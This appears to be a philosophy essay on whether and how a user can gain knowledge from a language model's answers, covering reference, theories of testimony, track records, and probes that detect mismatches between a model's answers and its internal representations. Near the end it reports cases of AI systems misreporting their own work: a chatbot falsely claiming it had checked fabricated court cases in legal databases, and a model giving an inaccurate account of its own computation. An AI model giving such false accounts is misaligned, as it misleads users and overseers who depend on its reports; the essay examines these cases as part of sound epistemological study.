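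Saul Kripke explained such cases by a chain of use. Someone names a person or thing, and others pick up the name. Later speakers refer to the same thing because their use of the name goes back to that first naming, even if most of what they believe about the thing is wrong. Hilary Putnam added that speakers rely on experts. A man who can't tell elms from beeches may have the same picture in mind for both. If he points to an elm and says "This is a beech", he is still wrong, because his word "beech" refers to whatever trees the experts call beeches.

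Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that its rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people in both places had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

People also make claims about the world when their only evidence is a source. A boy who remembers only that his atlas lists Canberra as Australia's capital is making a claim about Australia when he says "Canberra is the capital", and he is wrong if the atlas is wrong. If a model's words work like the boy's, its sentence means what Ana takes it to mean, even though the model represents only what most sources say.

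### Whether a model's words refer

Ants crawling across sand might happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A passer-by could read the words, but the ants haven't said anything about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like the ants' trail or like a message with the same words from a person, Luke. Sceptics compare it to the trail, because a model trained on text receives only symbols, and a symbol's form doesn't determine what it stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people wrote the training text to refer to things, so its words have a history that leads back to Peano, and Luke has no better connection to him than that.

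They don't claim this settles the matter. Luke also belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, and they leave open whether a model does. To show how little contact with the world reference might require, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, and who learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to accept that Izzy's words refer. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out, so someone who thinks reference requires a mind can agree about Izzy and still deny that a model's words refer.

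Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider how a model's words could have meaning even if the model has no mind. A librarian has beliefs and intentions, while a library only passes on what people have written. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make it. They call this kind of meaning *derivative*.

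The meaning of new sentences is harder to explain because there is no original to copy. A program that picks single words at random might happen to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but Lederman and Mahowald count the result as a row of meaningful words, not a meaningful sentence. They think modern models are different because their output makes sense as a result of the sense in their training text. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from what people wrote.

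This would be enough for Ana, since people have often written that Canberra is the capital of Australia and a library can pass that on. It may not be enough for newly coined names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This appears to be Robespierre, but probably no one had called him Marion Starlight before, in which case the name couldn't have inherited its reference from the training text.

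Perhaps the reference came from the people who rated the model's answers, or from its developers, the user or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald have doubts about all four. For example, if a random process had generated the same prompt, "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre, though no user would have meant anything by it. They find it simpler to suppose that the model intends the name to stand for him. On *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, this is evidence that models have intentions. Someone who rejects interpretationism could instead say that "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to anyone, and this would not affect the reference of "Canberra".

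In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a bank customer, Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's calculations, but none of the intermediate numbers seems to mean anything by itself, and with different training data the same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer outside the system, in its causal history. They argue that existing externalist theories need some changes first, because philosophers modelled them too closely on human speakers.

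On their theory, an output can stand for whatever was the main cause of the information the system received in training. "Canberra" would then stand for the city, because the city is the main cause of what people have written under that name. The model wouldn't need any intentions for the word to stand for the city.

But Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, also warn that familiar words may have unfamiliar content. A system's output "Lucie is high risk" might mean something else, perhaps something that no human language can express. The model's "Yes" would be a mild example if it meant only that most sources name Canberra, because people can easily state that claim. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people could deal with unfamiliar contents by *bridging*, which means finding a claim of their own that serves a similar purpose. For instance, "I am in pain"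 reports what "ouch" expresses. Ana could bridge from "most sources say that Canberra is the capital" to "Canberra is the capital", but she would need a reason to think the sources are right.

### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that models have none. In one of their examples, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that she means that. What she said still seems false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention helped to determine what "bat" meant.

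Kripke himself held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people he learned it from. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he isn't referring to the emperor when he calls the animal. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since children use names successfully without being able to say anything sensible about linguistic communities. They leave open whether a model could have this kind of intention.

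Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that because developers train models to predict tokens, anything like beliefs in a model would be about which tokens go together, not about what the words refer to. They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket.

The point about "bat" is true only of the list the model starts with. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that attention then adjusts that list to the context, which can separate a river bank from a bank that lends money. The claim about training is also open to question. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without being given the rules or a description of the board. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of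 only 1.7%. So training on sequences of symbols can give a model information about what the symbols describe. Canberra is a harder case, though, because the moves in a game completely determine the position on the board, whereas sentences about Canberra don't make it the capital.

Grindrod also questions whether every meaningful use of a word needs an intention behind it. Intentions may have been needed to start a convention but not each time someone follows it. He borrows Gareth Evans's distinction between *producers* of a name, who deal directly with the thing it stands for, and *consumers*, who rely on information from others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod argues that a model can be one too. Evans thought that a consumer must at least intend to take part in the practice of using the name, so Grindrod has to drop that requirement.

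Ana's exchange is easier to interpret than most because she knew what she meant by her question. If the model answers "Yes", her question can supply the content, and the "Yes" only has to count as agreement. Even if it doesn't, Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that people can still gain knowledge from a model's output by giving it an *ersatz* meaning, interpreting it as if a competent speaker had produced it. A user who asks whether any mammals can fly, and reads that a bat can, naturally takes "bat" to mean the animal, because that reading answers the question and is more likely to teach her something.

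Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open whether users lose their justification if they wrongly believe that the model has asserted something. This mistake seems unlikely to matter for a user who relies on how often such outputs have been correct, because she can treat the sentence like an instrument reading.

A settled meaning doesn't make an answer more likely to be true. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has as good a history of meaningful use as "Canberra is the capital of Australia." *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) grants that a history of use can explain how a model's words connect with earlier human ones, but finds that this explanation leaves something underdescribed. In Ana's case, it doesn't cover whether the answer depends on the facts.

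### From what a speaker would say to what is so

If Ted Mark is right, the mismatch in the substitute case may disappear. His talk at the UC Irvine conference was titled "Oratio Obliqua and the Grammar of Large Language Models". *Oratio obliqua* is Latin for indirect speech, as in "The geographer says that Canberra is the capital." If a model's output is indirect speech with the opening words left out, then the output of a model that represents what geographers say matches what the model represents. But Ana ends up with a belief about Australia, so she has to infer it from a claim about geographers.

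Of Mark's conditions for this step, the speaker's authority matters most, since an authority would seldom assert something about her subject if it were false. If the speaker lacks that authority, even a perfect report of what the speaker would say can mislead. The model that Sturgeon and colleagues trained to play Darwin may have reported accurately what Darwin would have said about the aether, but Darwin is not an authority on modern physics.

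Mark describes the outputs as reports of what a speaker *would* say, yet he also requires that she actually say it. This makes no difference when the answer is Canberra, because many geographers have given that answer. For a question that no expert has answered, the model can only predict what an expert would conclude. A user would be entitled to rely on that prediction only if the model had a good record of predicting experts' conclusions on similar questions.

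Mark's condition that the user justifiably regard the model as a reliable reporter also seems too strict. Ana may never have thought of the model as reporting anyone's assertion, and may only have found that it is usually right about capitals. She then fails the condition, although her evidence may be as good as that of a user who meets it.

A model that tracks what *most sources* say raises a further problem, because a majority isn't a speaker with authority. The majority can include experts, people who copied them and people who guessed. Ana can safely infer p from "most sources say p" only if the majority says p because p is true.

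### One hundred questions

Suppose that 1,000 texts answer each of 100 questions, and a model always outputs the answer most of them give. That answer is right for 95 questions. On the other five, the model represents the sources correctly but its answers are false. If it had begun every answer with "Most sources say", all 100 would have been true.

Ana's question is one of the 95. Suppose 900 texts name Canberra, because their writers knew or checked that it was the capital, and the other 100 name another city. If Australia had chosen a different capital, most of the texts would have named that city instead, and the model would have output "No". The answer also doesn't depend on which texts the developers used. If they had discarded any 500 of them, at least 400 would still name Canberra and at most 100 would name another city. So Ana's belief depends on the facts and couldn't easily have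 been false. She may therefore know that Canberra is the capital, even though the model represents only what most sources say.

One of the other five questions is whether builders finished a certain village church in 1847. They did, but a guidebook misprinted the date as 1874. Of the 1,000 texts, 520 repeat the misprint and 480 give the right date, so a model trained on all of them would output "No". But the developers discard half of the texts at random to save money, and by chance most of the remaining 500 give the right date. The model therefore correctly represents that most of its sources give 1847, and it outputs "Yes".

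If the other majorities stay the same, the model is now right on 96 questions. But the user who asks about the church doesn't know when the builders finished it. The right date would have a majority in only about 9% of random draws of 500 texts, so with a different draw she would very probably have read a false answer. A researcher who examined the model wouldn't find this problem, because for both the church and Canberra, the model accurately represents what most of its sources say and gives a true answer.

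Now suppose an editor had checked the parish records, found the misprint and discarded texts so that most of those remaining gave the right date. The user could then know the date, because most of the remaining texts would give 1847 as a result of someone checking the facts. The editor might even have kept the same 500 texts as the lucky draw. The model's training, internal representations and answer could then be identical in both cases, but only the user whose model was trained on the editor's selection would know the date.

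## What the user's own evidence adds or takes away

The two users who asked about the church had the same evidence, but only one of them came to know the date. What a user can know therefore depends partly on facts she can't see. It also depends on her evidence, and philosophers disagree about how much evidence a hearer needs before she may believe what she is told. Almotahari notes that this dispute is about hearers, so people can take either side of it regardless of what they think a speaker must be like.

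### Reasons to trust and reasons to doubt

*Reductionism*, which goes back to David Hume, treats learning from testimony as a combination of perception, memory and inference. Ana sees the answer, remembers how such answers have turned out before and infers that this one is probably right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if she (a) has positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable that don't ultimately rest on testimony, and (b) has no undefeated defeater. *Non-reductionism*, which goes back to Thomas Reid, drops (a).

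Suppose a friend you know to be a highly reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night. Reductionists and non-reductionists agree that you may believe her. If a stranger tells you the same thing, and you have no reason to trust or doubt him, only non-reductionists think you may believe him. Reductionists object that this makes people gullible, since it would entitle a reader to believe any blogger she had never heard of. Non-reductionists reply that reductionists demand too much, because a three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to check her parents' record, yet seems to learn a great deal from them.

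Neither view requires Ana to know anything about activations. A reductionist wants her to have some record of the model's answers, but even a short one can help. If a model is wrong one time in ten and its errors are independent, it will get 30 questions in a row right only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). So if Ana has checked 30 answers about capitals and found no mistakes, she has good evidence that the model is wrong less than a tenth of the time on questions like these. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, adds that a user can use other models' records as evidence about a new model.

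If she looked the capitals up in an atlas, her reasons rest on the mapmaker's testimony, and condition (a) rules them out. It also rules out a company's published test results. She could check the model's sums for herself, or its claims about her own street, but its accuracy on those is weak evidence that it is right about foreign capitals. Taken strictly, reductionism implies that hardly anyone is justified in believing what a model says about Australia. It implies much the same about atlases, which is a good reason to relax condition (a).

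Non-reductionism looks easier to satisfy, but its presumption in favour of what people say may not extend to machines. Reid based the presumption on a natural human disposition to tell the truth. Reynolds argues that a model trained on text inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing", because it takes no responsibility as a speaker. Tyler Burge's version is wider. Unless someone has stronger reasons not to, it lets them accept anything intelligible that they find "presented as true", which on the wording alone includes Ana's "Yes".

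Even if the presumption covers models, a first-time user may not benefit from it. Lackey imagines Sam, who sees an alien drop what looks like a diary in English. He reads in it that tigers have eaten some of the alien's companions. The diary is accurate and Sam has no evidence against it, but believing it seems irrational. For all he knows, aliens write their diaries as fiction or use "not" to affirm things. Lackey concludes that a lack of defeaters isn't enough to make believing testimony rational.

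Perrine, in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*, replies that Sam does have a defeater. Sam knows many ways testimony can go wrong, and he knows he has no experience of aliens that would let him dismiss these dangers. A four-year-old who found the diary wouldn't know about the dangers, and Perrine thinks the child could learn from it.

By this reasoning, an adult who had never dealt with a language model would be in Sam's position, and both views would deny that she could simply take its word. A child who asked the same question might be entitled to believe the answer. Oddly, an adult who read the answer on a web page and thought a person had written it might be entitled to believe it too, since Perrine also allows that someone who doesn't realise where the diary came from can learn from it. *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony* (Malagutti,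 2023) objects that such replies rely on background information that non-reductionists claim not to need. The dispute matters less for experienced users, because they have some reasons to trust models and some to doubt them.

### A user who would believe anything

A hearer may have no reason to doubt a speaker and still be unable to respond to such a reason if it arose. In another of Lackey's cases, Bill trusts his friend so completely that he would believe her even with strong evidence that she was wrong. One day she tells him something true. She is a reliable speaker and Bill has no evidence against what she says, so he meets the plain non-reductionist condition. Lackey denies that Bill knows what she told him, because he would have believed it even if he had such evidence. Some non-reductionists avoid this problem by requiring hearers to watch for defeaters.

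If Bill's friend rarely makes mistakes, his belief may well be safe, and someone who thinks safety is enough for knowledge could insist that he knows. But all his protection against error comes from his friend. Ana is in the same position if she would have believed the model even if it had named Toronto as Australia's capital.

DuVall thinks it's harder to watch for trouble with a model, because it has no body language or tone of voice. This disadvantage may be smaller than it seems, since people aren't very good at spotting false testimony from other people either, according to evidence from social psychology reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia. DuVall also suggests that reflecting on how a model produces its answers "might always prove to be a defeater", because people may not want to trust a process that chooses probable tokens. But Ana can't work out from this description how often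 the resulting sentences are true, so it gives her a reason to look for a track record rather than to reject the answer.

### Why the usual tests work badly

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, examines five of the ways people judge a claim from an unfamiliar source and argues that each works badly for chatbots.

One way to judge a claim is to trust established authorities. Magnus denies that a chatbot could be an authority, because it models what people write and has no independent connection to the world they write about. Another way is to look at style. People who write like physicists usually know some physics, because they learned the language and the subject together, but a model can write like a physicist whether or not what it writes is true.

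Plausible content is no better as a sign that an answer is right, though implausible content can be a useful warning. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a little-known idea in philosophy, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can see that this is wrong, because neither Popper nor Lewis appears in the name. But someone who knows little about Australia would find Sydney at least as plausible a capital as Canberra.

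*Calibration* means testing a source on what you already know and then trusting it on the rest. This is sensible with a human expert, because it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ended exactly where yours did. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the thesis at the start of a conversation, it answered that it had no information. But when he first asked about inductive risk, a related and much-discussed topic, it could answer that question well and then write several paragraphs about the thesis, often terrible ones. A user who had checked the first answer would have been wrongly confident in the second.

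*Sampling* means believing only what several sources agree on. Magnus thinks that asking the same chatbot several times adds little, but that depends on which kind of error the user is worried about. A model that guesses "Yes" or "No" with equal probability will give the same answer in five new conversations only one time in 16, so repeating the question is a fair test for the absent case. It is unlikely to expose an error that comes from a strong association, because the model will probably repeat the error every time.

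Magnus's example comes from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. Many chatbots can now search the web and link to the pages they find, so a user can follow the link and judge the page by the usual methods. But she is then relying on the page, and Magnus asks why anyone who consults traditional sources would need the chatbot as well. His survey establishes that a user can't judge a chatbot's reliability from what appears on the screen, though he admits it doesn't prove that chatbots can't be trusted. She needs a record of how well the chatbot has answered similar questions, and Magnus warns that such a record may not apply to another topic, another wording or next month's version of the model.

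### When a user learns of a mismatch

Suppose a researcher tells Ana that a probe disagreed with the model's "Yes". This could be one of several kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a belief is false, such as an atlas that names Sydney. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the support for a belief, as when you learn that the person who told you something is a joker. Lackey adds *normative* defeaters, which are doubts a person ought to have given the available evidence, whether or not she has them.

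A mismatch that nobody has detected is none of these. It can stop Ana from knowing only if it makes the answer unreliable or lucky. If the app displays a warning beside the answer and she ignores it, she may have a normative defeater. If she knew the answer on Monday and first sees the warning on Tuesday, she may lose that knowledge. Even a false warning about the model could have this effect, just as Millicent could no longer know about the badger after a surgeon wrongly told her that her eyes were faulty.

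How much a warning should worry her depends on the model. Take an ordinary one, whose answers usually follow its representations and are right 93% of the time. Suppose that a probe disagrees with 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Then 0.93 × 0.05 = 0.0465 of all answers are right although the probe disagrees, and 0.07 × 0.60 = 0.042 are wrong and the probe disagrees. After a disagreement:

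P(right | disagreement) = 0.0465 / (0.0465 + 0.042) = 0.0465 / 0.0885 ≈ 0.53

Ana's confidence should fall from 93% to about 53%. It falls no further because the model gives far more right answers than wrong ones, so the probe's false alarms, though rare, slightly outnumber the errors it catches.

The reversing model gives the opposite result. Its answer contradicts its representation in 98% of cases. The answer is right in 95% of those cases (0.931 / 0.98), but in only 5% of the others. If Ana knew she was using this model, learning of a mismatch should reassure her slightly, and learning of a match should make her give up her belief.

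The general rule is simplest in terms of odds. Let *f* be the share of right answers that come with a disagreement, and *h* the share of wrong answers that do:

odds of being right after a disagreement = odds before × f/h

For the ordinary model, *f*/*h* is 0.05/0.60, or one twelfth. For the reversing model, it is about 1.4. If *f* and *h* are equal, a disagreement doesn't make the answer any more or less likely to be right.

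Ana can therefore conclude little from a report of a mismatch until she knows how mismatches correlate with errors in that model. If she doesn't know, she has grounds for suspending judgment, but further information can remove the doubt. Malagutti gives the example of someone who distrusts Sam, a frequent liar, and then learns that Sam passed an extremely reliable polygraph test while making his statement. For Ana, the equivalent would be a study showing that this model's answers are usually right even when they don't match its representations.

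In practice she would rarely start from complete ignorance, since researchers have not yet found a model that regularly reverses its representations. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that her model is the reversing one and a 99% chance that it is the ordinary one. A mismatch is about eleven times as likely with the reversing model, so after the report she should raise that 1% to about 10%. The chance that her answer is right is still only about 57%.

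The question matters too. The next table uses the same invented probe and assumes it has the same error rates on every topic.

| Question | Chance of being right before the probe's result | After a disagreement | After an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known capital | 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.96% |
| An average question | 93% | 53% | 97% |
| A village mayor | 60% | 11% | 78% |

If the model almost never makes mistakes about national capitals, Ana should go on believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia even when the probe's result conflicts with the model's answer, because the probe is far more likely to be wrong than the answer. Someone who asked about a village mayor should stop believing the answer after such a conflict.

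### What a false explanation costs the user

Muhammad observes in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* that people often treat a model's polished explanations as if they were reasons. When an explanation turns out to be false, the user's loss depends on what she used it for.

Ana, who already believed the "Yes", can keep her belief, but a user who believed an answer only because of the explanation has to give up the answer too. Magnus describes a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real. It replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, but it had no way of consulting those databases, and the cases didn't exist. Even if one of the cases had happened to exist, a lawyer who believed in it only because of the supposed check wouldn't have known it was real.

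A false account of a model's steps can still contain a good argument. Claude misdescribed its own computation when it claimed to have added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but the method works: 6 + 9 is 15, and 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, which gives 95. A user who follows these steps has worked out the sum herself and doesn't have to trust the model. Ana, however, can't work out Australia's capital from a description of how a model found it.

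Ana may also want to know why Canberra is the capital. On Alison Hills's account, which DuVall summarises, to understand why something is so, a person must believe it, believe the right explanation, and be able to do things like put the explanation in her own words and draw conclusions from it. Suppose the model adds that Canberra is the capital because it is Australia's largest city. This is a mistake about Australia, not about the model's own steps, and Ana can know the answer without knowing why it is true. But if the supposed reason convinced her, her belief about the capital rests on a falsehood.

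A false explanation may also be evidence about the answer, and the rule for probes applies here too. Claude got the sum right despite explaining it falsely, but when it worked backwards from a hint, its answer could only be as good as the hint. *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency* notes that research on whether written reasoning is faithful to a model's computation has mostly looked at patterns of inputs and outputs. Such research would be enough for Ana's purposes if researchers also recorded how often the answers were wrong when the explanations were unfaithful.

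### Whether it matters that she thinks the model believes its answer

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) remark in *Deflating Deflationism* that many people feel compelled to treat language models as if they had inner lives like ours. Ana may similarly assume that the model believes what it told her, but in the absent and opposed cases it does not.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this assumption is always false, because a language model has no mechanisms for forming, holding or revising beliefs, and users easily confuse its fluency with reliability. "Always" is too strong, given Mendozza and Søgaard's evidence that some models have states like beliefs. But the assumption could harm Ana even if it were only sometimes false. DuVall points out that we trust a neighbour who tells us what time the fireworks start partly because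 we suppose she formed her belief much as we form ours. We would trust her less if we found out that she had shaken a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives random answers. If Ana's trust in the model depends entirely on a similar supposition, she has no other reason to trust it when the supposition turns out to be false.

DuVall imagines two laboratories with equally accurate results, one that works carefully and one that makes every decision with a magic 8-ball, and argues that we should trust the careful one more. This example is less convincing than the one about the neighbour. We distrust the 8-ball because we know that nothing connects its answers with the facts. If its answers matched those of careful science for years, we would have good reason to think that they were connected with the facts after all.

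On the other side, Faulkner (2009), reviewing Lackey's *Learning from Words*, argues that the central cases of testimony involve people telling us what they believe. But he accepts that someone could learn from Bertha by treating her "as a thermometer" and relying on how often her reports are right. If Ana has checked 30 of the model's answers, she has this kind of evidence whether or not she thinks the model has beliefs. A driver who sincerely thinks her car gets thirsty can still learn from the fuel gauge that the tank is low. A user who follows the advice in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* and only treats the model *as if* it were a testifier has no false belief about it.

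On Goldman's early theory, Ana's mistake matters if the model's belief is an important link in the chain as she reconstructs it. So the assumption does the most harm to a first-time user whose only reason to trust the answer is that the model wouldn't say "Yes" unless it believed it, and much less to someone who has a record to rely on.

Expecting a model to behave like a person can mislead Ana about what to watch for. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia will usually give the same answer when the question is reworded, and will often hesitate when unsure of an answer. With that expectation, Ana may take a confident answer about a village mayor as a sign that the model isn't guessing. She could know that Canberra is the capital and still, for the same reason, accept the model's next answer without checking it.
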